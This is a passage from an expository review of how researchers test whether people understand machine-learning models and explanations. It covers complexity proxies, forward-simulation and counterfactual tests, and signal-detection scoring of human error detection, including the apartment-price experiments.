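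This evidence is suggestive at best. With so few participants, none of the differences were statistically significant. Practice probably explains only a little of the improvement, but this was tested on only one person, who took the same quiz ten times and became about 2 seconds faster. Machine learning researchers also read decision trees more easily than most users would. The score measures only speed, so it doesn't penalize wrong answers, although accuracy stayed above 85%. Speed may not be what users want, either. Lage and colleagues cite an older case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

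### Why a rough measure of the right thing can win

People can answer questions about only a few inputs, whereas a program can compute a proxy over thousands. Lage and colleagues simulated this limit by treating one proxy as the true measure of legibility and estimating it from a small sample of inputs. The tree that was best by the true measure often ranked higher under this estimate than under a different proxy computed on all the inputs. This held for every data set, though neural networks needed larger samples than trees.

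The reason is that sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, while the error from measuring the wrong quantity stays the same. Suppose people need 20 seconds on average to predict the output of tree A and 26 seconds for tree B, and that times vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. With eight inputs per tree, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{8} + \frac{8^2}{8}} = 4 \text{ seconds}$$

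The true difference of 6 seconds is 1.5 times the standard error, so if the errors are roughly normal, the test ranks the trees correctly about 93% of the time. With 16 inputs, the figure is 98%. If tree A has 31 nodes and tree B has 15, node count ranks them wrongly every time, even if a program counts the nodes exactly.

The simulation left out a second source of noise, the differences between people. Lage and colleagues first tried their method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, with different participants for each tree. A tree with medium-length paths took 33 people 31.6 seconds on average, and a tree with long paths took 24 people 30.9 seconds. The standard errors were 2 to 3 seconds, too large to distinguish the trees in this pilot. Using the same few people for every tree removed much of this noise, but the results describe only those people.

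### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

The search over trees shows which models people handled quickly, but the trees differ in many properties at once. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied such properties separately in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They wrote decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that a person can read in any order, by hand to control their structure. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

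The rule sets varied in three kinds of complexity. They had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. They also introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Some sets named each concept and defined it on a separate line, while others wrote out the combination wherever it occurred. Finally, the conditions relevant to a question appeared 2 to 5 times in the rules.

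Participants did three tasks with the rules in view. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a suggested recommendation agreed with the rules, or judged whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any answer.

| Change to the rule set | Change in response time, medicines / meals | Change in rated difficulty (scale of 1 to 5), medicines / meals |
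|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s / +1.0 s | +0.05 / +0.05 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s / +1.6 s | +0.12 / +0.12 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s / +5.9 s | +0.18 / +0.25 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s / −7.9 s | −0.23 / −0.12 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 s / +0.9 s | +0.06 / +0.07 |

A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. After correction for the number of tests, both effects of concepts on time were significant for medicines and meals. The effects of size were significant in only one of the two, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Lage and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers have worked on reducing overlap between rules, which amounts to limiting repetition, although length and new concepts seem to matter more.

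The researchers were surprised that naming concepts slowed people down, since a name should save the reader from working through the same combination twice. They suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. The names were also new to the participants, and concepts that users already know may work better. Still, replacing a long condition with a name would improve the score on a proxy that counts only rule length, even though it made people slower in this experiment.

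No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so difficulty probably led them to take longer rather than make more mistakes, and the practice questions had already screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes. The usefulness of these proxies therefore depends on whether understanding is measured by accuracy or by answering time. If the pass mark is a share of correct answers, the experiment gives no reason to think that a ten-line set would fail where a two-line set passes, and any performance lost by cutting the rules to two lines brings no benefit. A pass mark based on answering time could distinguish the two sets.

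Rated difficulty mostly followed response time, which may mean that people can judge legibility for themselves. But *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, notes that workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may simply dislike slow tasks.

People become less accurate when following a model takes enough arithmetic. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) counted the operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, that a program performs to compute one output. In one tree, an input that reached a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations and an input that reached depth 10 took 32. The study asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into probabilities)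 and small neural networks, then to say what each model would output after a small change to the input. As the operation count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and they could no longer follow the largest networks. This is good evidence that the operation count is a useful proxy across a wide range of models. But participants saw the trees as diagrams and the other models as worksheets to fill in, so part of the trend may come from the presentation.

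A proxy can also have the expected effect on average and still be a poor predictor for any one answer. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people chose between pairs of solutions to an optimization problem. Computed differences in complexity explained at most about 5% of the variation in how quickly they chose. Adding stable differences between the participants raised the figure to 65%.

### Metrics for explanations

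When the model is a black box, the proxy usually describes an explanation of it. A *counterfactual explanation* shows a change to the input that would change the model's output. For example, the model would classify the same mushroom as edible if it had a different smell. Researchers commonly score these explanations by how few features change, how far the new input is from the original, or how closely it resembles real data.

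Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, computed seven such metrics for 85 explanations of models trained on mushroom, obesity and heart disease data. They had 167 people rate the explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction, and averaged the five ratings. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating. This metric compares the new input's distance to examples of its predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. The trust score's correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in average ratings. The other six metrics had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

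Some correlations were stronger within individual data sets than overall, and their direction varied. For mushrooms, several metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with ratings such as satisfaction, which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the significant correlations were positive, at 0.37 to 0.52, which they read as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, they found no significant correlations. The data sets differ however the ratings were coded, but the direction of each preference depends on the coding, because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no".

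Combining metrics did not solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations in five kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind predicted ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the mean rating. Their most detailed example is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best result from 127 combinations tried on 25 explanations.

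The study could have missed weaker relationships. With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.5. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, and noisy ratings pull every correlation towards zero. A metric good enough to replace people should still have shown a detectable correlation. But the participants only rated the explanations, and nobody tested whether people could use them.

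*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a proxy that measures how accurately an explanation shows what drove the model's output. The study showed 200 people curves in which a single peak or dip determined a simulated classifier's answer. A highlighted region overlapped that peak or dip by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice questions with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 new curves.

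| Overlap with the decisive part | Correct predictions (50% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The proxy predicts how well people perform only over part of its range. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the data rule out a gain of 10 points or more. A developer who gave up model performance to move an explanation from 55% to 70% would help people almost not at all in this task. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, which score perfectly on the proxy, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of the answers right.

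Their results also limit what anyone can conclude from ratings. In the 70% group, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, although both groups barely beat guessing. This limit applies to some of the best evidence for proxies, which comes from ratings. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) studied the curves that people read in a generalized additive model. Across 144 curves, the number of peaks and troughs explained 86.4% of the variation in the average mental effort that people reported. The number is an excellent proxy for perceived effort, but the study did not establish that people make fewer mistakes with curves that have fewer peaks and troughs.

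### How the choice changes the price of simplicity

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured the performance lost to simplification and how people responded to the simplified versions. They started from a formula that multiplies all the features of a loan or a purchase, each raised to a fitted power, and simplified it in stages. Pruning keeps only the features with the largest powers. A directional rule also drops the sizes of the powers and keeps only whether each feature raises or lowers the risk. A scorecard turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition worth some number of points, and a tally gives every condition one point.

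The performance score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events such as defaults. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on the loan data and 0.09 on the fraud data.

| Form | Loan default | Account fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula (42 features for loans, 6 for fraud) | 0.886 | 0.647 |
| Pruned formula | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 |
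| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 |

Participants saw every form except the full formula. When asked how a stated condition affected the prediction, they gave 92–100% right answers for all four forms, but they found the three simpler ones easier to understand than the pruned formula. If a form passes when at least 90% of answers are right, the pruned formula passes, and the legibility cost on the loan data is at most 0.001. If a form passes only when people find it easier than the pruned formula, the directional rule is the best that passes, and the cost is 0.244. On the fraud data, the same change raises the cost only from zero to 0.008.

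Only 36 people took part, and the comprehension question was easy. A harder one might have shown differences between the forms. Lumadjeng and colleagues also split most features at their median instead of looking for better cut-off points, so a well-designed scorecard would probably lose less. Participants who worked in finance or risk mostly preferred the directional rule for practical use, while AI researchers mostly preferred the scorecard or tally, so no single computed measure of simplicity can match both groups' preferences.

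### The case for proxies

The argument for proxies is mainly practical. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of computed metrics for explanations, credits them with producing objective numbers and saving time and money. It adds that human evaluation is prone to confirmation bias, especially when developers judge their own systems. The savings are large. In the Mechanical Turk pilot, each tree needed about 28 usable responses at $2 each, so testing all 500 trees on one data set would have cost about $28,000, not counting people whose answers the researchers had to discard. A program can compute all four proxies for the same trees at almost no cost.

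Proxies can also guide training. A learning algorithm may compare thousands of candidate models or make thousands of small adjustments, each requiring a legibility score, and no study with people could supply that many. Even the search guided by response times relied on proxies at the start. Before any participant saw a tree, Lage and colleagues had limited the depth of the trees to seven and removed leaves that did not improve accuracy.

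A sensible compromise is to use proxies to shortlist models and then have people choose from the shortlist. The wrong proxy may exclude the most accurate model that people could have understood, which would make the measured cost too high. Keeping the best models under each of several proxies reduces that risk. *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, proposes that researchers treat the value of sparsity or stability as a hypothesis and test it by measuring how well people perform a specific task.

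It is uncertain how far the result of such a test carries over to other settings. In the 2019 experiments on decision sets, the effects of complexity were similar for meals and medicines and across all three tasks, so Lage and colleagues suggested that general design principles may exist. But the rule sets for meals and medicines had the same logical structures and differed only in wording and apparent stakes. In the studies where the best proxy varied, the data sets had different structures. Until someone finds a proxy that works across such differences, a researcher who has validated one on mushroom data should test it again before using it on census records.

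## Testing whether people can predict the model

The most direct way to check whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. Forward simulation and counterfactual prediction both score these predictions. Neither test depends on the model's internals, so researchers can compare a short rule list and a black box on the same scale. But the scores depend heavily on which inputs the evaluators see and what they already know, and a careless choice of inputs or evaluators can make a model look legible when nobody understands it.

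### How the two tests work

Hase and Bansal tested people before and after they saw explanations. Their forward simulation test had four phases:

1. The evaluator studies 16 examples, each with its true answer and the model's output.
2. Without looking back at the examples, the evaluator predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The evaluator studies the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
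4. The evaluator again predicts the model's output for the inputs from phase 2.

The counterfactual prediction test had two rounds and no separate learning phase. In each round, the evaluator saw an input, its true answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, the evaluator also saw an explanation of the original output.

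In both tests, an answer scores a point if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The effect of the explanations is the percentage of answers that match when people see them minus the percentage that match when they don't. Testing whether the model itself meets a legibility requirement takes a different baseline, the score of people who know the task but have never seen the model. If people predict a model's output correctly 85% of the time from examples alone and 87% with an explanation, the explanation adds little, but the model may still be legible.

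### Guessing the true answer

Suppose a model decides 90 of 100 loan applications correctly. The evaluators are experienced loan officers who know the right decision every time but nothing about the model, so they always predict the right decision. They score 90% but miss all ten of the model's errors, which are the cases where predicting the model would have been most useful.

More generally, let $c$ be the model's accuracy and $k$ the evaluators' own accuracy on a task with two possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, guessing the true answer gives an expected score of

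$$A = kc + (1-k)(1-c)$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $k = 0.95$, the score is still 86%.

If evaluators are right more than half the time, this score rises with the model's accuracy, so it makes accurate models look legible and pushes the measured legibility cost towards zero. Suppose a black box has 92% accuracy, a decision tree has 86%, and the pass mark is 85%. Evaluators who always give the true answer will match the black box 92% of the time and the tree 86% of the time. Both models pass, so the measured cost is zero, even though the evaluators have learned nothing about either model.

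The usual remedy is to test people on equal numbers of cases that the model gets right and wrong. Then $c = 0.5$ in the test sample, and evaluators who guess the true answer score 50%, however expert they are. If people can trace the tree well enough to score 80% but score only 50% on the black box, only the tree passes a 70% threshold, and the legibility cost is 6 percentage points.

A balanced sample no longer represents everyday use. Someone who correctly predicts 80% of the model's right answers and 60% of its errors scores 70% on a balanced sample. In everyday use, where the model is right 90% of the time, the same person would score 78%, which is lower than the score of the loan officers who know nothing about the model. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this confusion.

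Balancing also fails if evaluators tend to make the same mistakes as the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) makes this point about language models used in place of human evaluators. To score 70% on a balanced sample, such an evaluator must reproduce at least 40% of the model's errors, and it can do so without seeing any of the model's outputs. Hiding what the outputs mean removes some of this advantage. In a preliminary study, Rawshan and colleagues renamed "poisonous" and "edible" as types 1 and 2, so that participants could not rely on what they knew about mushrooms.

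### Five explanation methods under the same controls

Hase and Bansal balanced their samples in this way, and in the counterfactual test they also made sure that half of the edits left the output unchanged. They added three other controls that earlier studies had often lacked:

- They kept the explained examples separate from the forward test inputs. Some explanations state the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees one for a test input can simply read off the answer.
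- They measured how well people predicted the model from the same examples without explanations.
- They required an answer for every input. Otherwise, an explanation that covers only a few easy cases could get a high score because people skip the rest.

An explanation can also reveal the answer less directly, as the single-pixel explanations of handwritten digits did. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) describe the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output.

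The participants in Hase and Bansal's study were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. After exclusions and some repeat sessions, they provided 2,166 responses. One neural network classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

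- LIME fits a small weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input and shows the weights.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the model will very probably keep the same output.
- Prototype shows the most similar case from a set that the model uses to classify new inputs.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends when the output changes.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. The text and tabular columns combine both tests, and the last two columns combine both kinds of data.

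| | Text | Tabular | Forward simulation | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped on tabular data, and Prototype helped with counterfactual prediction. No method clearly improved both tests on text, and combining the methods didn't clearly help either.

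These results are weaker evidence against explanations than they may appear. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate, so several methods could have useful effects that the study was too small to detect. One of the two significant results could also be due to chance, since 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one even if no explanation worked. In the forward test, people studied the examples a second time when the explanations appeared, so any gain there could partly come from the extra study.

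One of the movie reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model rated the review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave people no way to tell what the model would do. The model rated the edited review as negative, which only 7 of 13 people predicted after seeing explanations of various kinds.

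The choice of test affects the measured cost of legibility, in this case lost accuracy, because Prototype replaces the original network with a different model, while LIME leaves the network as it is. On the census data, Prototype was 81.9% accurate and the original network 83.5%. On the reviews, the figures were 80.6% and 80.9%. If the requirement is a significant gain on tabular data, LIME meets it with no loss of accuracy. If it is a significant gain in counterfactual prediction, only Prototype meets it, and accuracy falls by 1.6 points on the census data and 0.3 on the reviews. If it is a significant gain on text, no method meets it, so the cost is undefined. Significance is a poor pass mark, since a larger study could let more methods pass without any of them improving.

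### Weights, rules and memory

LIME presents weights and Anchor presents rules, but they differ in many other ways. Rawshan and colleagues compared the two forms more directly. They approximated a neural network with a weighted sum and with a decision tree, and chose test cases so that each approximation matched the network on 90% of them. Participants saw the weights, the tree, or a hybrid that showed one or the other at random on each trial. Everyone did 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual trials, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The 340 participants had passed a comprehension check that screened out 300 others, so the results describe people who found the explanations relatively easy to follow.

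In forward simulation, the better form depended on both the dataset and whether people could still see the explanation. When they could see it, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs from the tree and 65.6% from the weights. From memory, they correctly predicted 72.3% of the wine-quality outputs if they had learned the weights and 63.9% if they had learned the tree. Hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, nor did hiding the explanations in the hybrid group.

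Whether people can see the explanation while predicting the model could change the reported legibility cost. Suppose a wine company can use either a tree with 84% accuracy or a weighted sum with 80%, people predict them as well as they did in this experiment, and the pass mark is 70%. If people can see the explanation, the tree passes and the cost is zero. If they have to work from memory, the tree fails and the weighted sum passes, so the cost is 4 percentage points.

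In the preliminary study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud to learn how they reasoned. Students with the tree followed it from the top, comparing one attribute with a threshold at each step. This is easy with the tree on a screen, but someone working from memory can take the wrong branch if they forget one threshold. Some students with the weights multiplied and added approximate numbers. Others remembered only which attributes pushed the output in each direction and checked whether their values were high or low, which doesn't require remembering exact numbers.

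The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer model of these strategies, and fitted it to each participant's answers. In its simulations of the wine task, the rough impression was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the mental arithmetic, which the large attribute values made difficult. On mushrooms, the arithmetic was right 62.7% of the time and the rough impression 52.8%. For the hybrid group, CoXAM mostly followed the tree, partly because this took less time. CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy well, but the figures for each strategy are simulated and aren't direct evidence of what participants did.

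The editing task tested counterfactual prediction by asking people to change one attribute to flip the network's output, a task where guessing doesn't score 50%. On wine, people with the weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and people with the tree in 26.8%. On mushrooms, the three groups did not differ significantly. People with the tree typically moved an attribute just past one of the tree's thresholds. On wine this often failed because those thresholds did not match the points where the network's output changed. CoXAM also attributed about 43% of the trials with the tree to people repeating an earlier change, a strategy that was quick but had the lowest success rate.

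### A value at one point or a change around it

The mismatch between the tree and the network shows why the two tests can disagree. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output at one point, $f(x)$. In counterfactual prediction, the person sees $f(x)$ and predicts $f(x')$ at a nearby point $x'$, which tests whether they know how the output changes around $x$. An explanation can be right about most points and still put the boundary between two outputs in the wrong place.

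Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant who earns more than $50,000, but an evaluator believes the limit is $55,000. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the evaluator is wrong only about those who earn between $50,000 and $55,000, and so scores 95% on forward simulation. Now suppose the counterfactual test adds $10,000 to the incomes of rejected applicants who earn between $40,000 and $50,000. The model approves them all, but the evaluator expects it to approve only those who started above $45,000, and so scores 50% with the same belief.

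A person can also understand a property of a model without being able to predict its decisions. Someone who knows only that a lender's model is monotone in income can be sure that a raise will not undo an approval, but cannot predict the decision on a new applicant.

In Hase and Bansal's tests, Prototype explanations raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points, while the 2.6-point fall in forward accuracy was not significant. Memory may explain part of the difference, because people could see the explanation during the counterfactual test but had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples during the forward test. Some said this was difficult.

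The choice of edits to a question can matter more than the model's explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict a language model's yes-or-no answers to edited versions of factual questions. Participants saw the model's answer to the original question, first alone and then with the model's explanation.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
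|---|---|---|
| A quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| New version written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |

The explanations improved accuracy by 1 to 6 points, while the kind of edit changed it by up to 46. With a pass mark of 70%, the language model would count as legible on the first three kinds of question and fail on the other two. Many participants assumed that the model would give the same answer as before, which works when the new question means almost the same thing. A counterfactual test should therefore report how often this assumption alone would have been right and subtract that score as well.

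Im and colleagues tested counterfactual prediction with a model that detected trains and buses in images. They asked 43 people with some machine learning experience to predict whether the model's output would change after part of an image was blurred. Each person first studied 32 examples, then answered 12 questions. People without explanations were right 56.9% of the time. With saliency maps, average accuracy ranged from 54.2% to 68.1%. None of the differences were significant, even for an artificial "oracle" map that the researchers designed to show as clearly as possible how the model would respond.

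Each of the seven groups had only about six people, so the study could have missed a gain of 11 points. The participants' written comments are more informative. Among people without explanations, 83.3% mentioned that blurring did not change the model's output when it had detected no train or bus, compared with 12.5% of those who saw ordinary saliency maps and 33.3% of those who saw the oracle maps. The group without explanations was tiny, but the maps may have drawn attention to individual images and away from a simple rule that held across all of them.

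People may predict a model well without knowing its rule. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people predicted well from fully correct explanations, but only 12 of them could describe the peaks and dips that determined the classifier's answers. Nine described the wrong pattern and two reported none, although some of these 11 may have learned the right pattern without being able to put it into words. People who predict a model well may also miss its errors. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's weights were better at predicting it but worse at catching its mistakes.

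### Asking people whether they understand

Many studies ask people to rate how well they understand a model or how clear an explanation is. These ratings are quick to collect and work for almost any presentation, but they measure whether people believe they understand. After reading the explanations, Hong and Roth's participants raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If a model counted as understandable at an average confidence of 4, this one would fail without the explanations and pass with them, even though they hardly improved participants' predictions.

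Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted success in the counterfactual test. On text, accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when the rating was 5 instead of 4, and the range on tabular data was similar. These ranges don't rule out a modest relationship. But people rated the Composite explanations among the best, and those explanations did not clearly help them predict the model.

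Ratings may be more informative when the explanations are accurate. Baer and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 between ratings and prediction accuracy among people whose explanations were fully correct. In the group with 85% overlap, most correlations were near zero, although some people still predicted well. Someone who doesn't already know that an explanation is accurate therefore has little reason to trust the ratings.

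An explanation that people find easy to understand can also encourage them to infer too much from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer".

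People were right about what an explanation showed 85% of the time for a map of how two features affect the output, 68% for a chart of feature importance, 53% for counterfactual explanations, and 50% for the model's full structure. But they were significantly worse at recognizing the limits of the map and the chart than those of the counterfactual explanations, where 39% answered correctly. One of the statements was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart could not support this because it showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction. Someone who inferred the direction from the chart would be guessing in a counterfactual test.

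People who wrongly drew such conclusions were also more confident than those who recognized that they could not draw them. But clarity does not fully explain the misreadings. The model's full structure was the hardest of the four explanations to understand, yet people did not recognize its limits significantly better than the limits of the two clearer explanations.

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues showed 252 people explanations of rejected loan applications and asked them 12 questions, four of which were about whether the model would approve a new application. Participants' ratings of their own understanding and confidence together accounted for 24% of the variation in scores. Some explanations gave a single set of values that would lead to approval, while others gave a range for each feature. People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions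 correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for single values, and they also reported better understanding. The analysis did not adjust for this difference between the groups, so the link between ratings and scores may partly reflect which type of explanation people saw rather than how well each person understood it.

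## Testing whether people can catch the model's mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still accept it when it is wrong. An error detection test measures whether they notice the mistake. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for this kind of human oversight in high-risk uses of AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats finding wrong outputs as signal detection, where a person must pick out a signal, here a wrong output, from everything that resembles it. The same procedure works for any output that a checker can mark right or wrong, including a language model's written solutions.

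### Choosing the errors

A tester can use the model's real mistakes or plant errors in correct outputs. Real mistakes show how the model fails in practice, but an accurate model makes few of them, and someone has to establish the right answers. Planted errors are plentiful and come with known right answers, but whoever plants them decides how hard they are to find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a group of language models gave to teaching videos. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off. With a pass mark of 50%, the system would pass only on the 4-point errors.

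The errors should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on the papers. Seven errors were missed by every reviewer, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

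The evaluators must see both correct and wrong outputs, in random order and without knowing how many are wrong. If every output in the test is wrong, an evaluator can get a perfect score by rejecting everything without reading it.

### Scoring hits and false alarms separately

The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects. The *false alarm rate* $F$ is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. Signal detection theory combines them into two numbers:

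$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the evaluator tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and the bias $c$ is negative for an evaluator who tends to reject. *Interacting with fallible AI* scores people's responses to AI advice this way. It first adds 0.5 to every count, because a rate of 0% or 100% has no finite $z$.

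Suppose three evaluators each judge 20 wrong outputs and 20 correct ones. The last column includes the correction.

| Evaluator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 50% | 1.18 |
| Selective | 70% | 20% | 1.29 |

The evaluator who rejects everything catches every error but cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the only requirement were that evaluators catch 80% of errors, any model this person reviewed would pass, and the legibility cost would be zero. The most discerning of the three evaluators would fall short of 80%.

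False alarms matter even more in everyday use, where most outputs are correct. If a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the selective evaluator catches 35 errors and wrongly rejects 190 correct outputs. Rejecting everything would catch the other 15 errors but also reject the other 760 correct outputs. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test in which half the outputs are wrong may overstate how many errors they would catch in everyday use.

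Motivation and instructions can change bias without changing sensitivity. In a visual search experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, one group raised more false alarms than the control group, but sensitivity did not differ significantly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also distinguishes bias from sensitivity, in people who take advice from an AI. In one of its data sets, on spotting deception, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice, even if they got no better at spotting its errors.

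Some studies still do not report both rates. Litvak's best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 errors, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so the reviewer may also have flagged many sound passages. The experts in *EduPanel* rated their agreement with each output on a scale, so their ratings of wrong and correct outputs can be compared directly, without a cut-off. They rated a planted error lower than a correct output 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

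### The apartment-price experiments

The best-known evidence that showing people more of a model can make them worse at catching its errors comes from the apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The study ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants used a linear model with either two or eight features, and either saw its weights or used it as a black box.

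The two-feature model used the number of bathrooms and the square footage. Its published predictions imply the formula

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

in dollars. The researchers exploited the large weight on bathrooms by inventing an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The formula gives \$1,516,000, which participants saw as \$1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to \$816,000. Anyone who could see the weights could in principle work out that two surplus bathrooms had added \$700,000. Every participant could also see all eight features of each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignored.

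In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The two unusual apartments came last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for eleven of the twelve apartments.

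People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at forward simulation, meaning that their guesses were closest to the model's predictions. The average error differed by as much as \$129,000 between groups. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, their average estimate was \$1.48 million, almost exactly the model's inflated price. Participants with visible weights corrected the overpricing significantly less than those with a black box.

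The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for \$649,000, but the two-feature model predicted \$1.19 million. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's. Even so, the estimates of people who could see the model's weights were further from the sale price than those of people with a black box, and a separate group with no model came closer than either.

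The later experiments changed the procedure to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | Correction of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Less with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | All prices divided by ten | Less with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model; no guess at its output | No significant difference |
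| 4, no warning | 397 | No guess at the model's output; two features only | Less with visible weights |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a message about the unusual layout | No significant difference |

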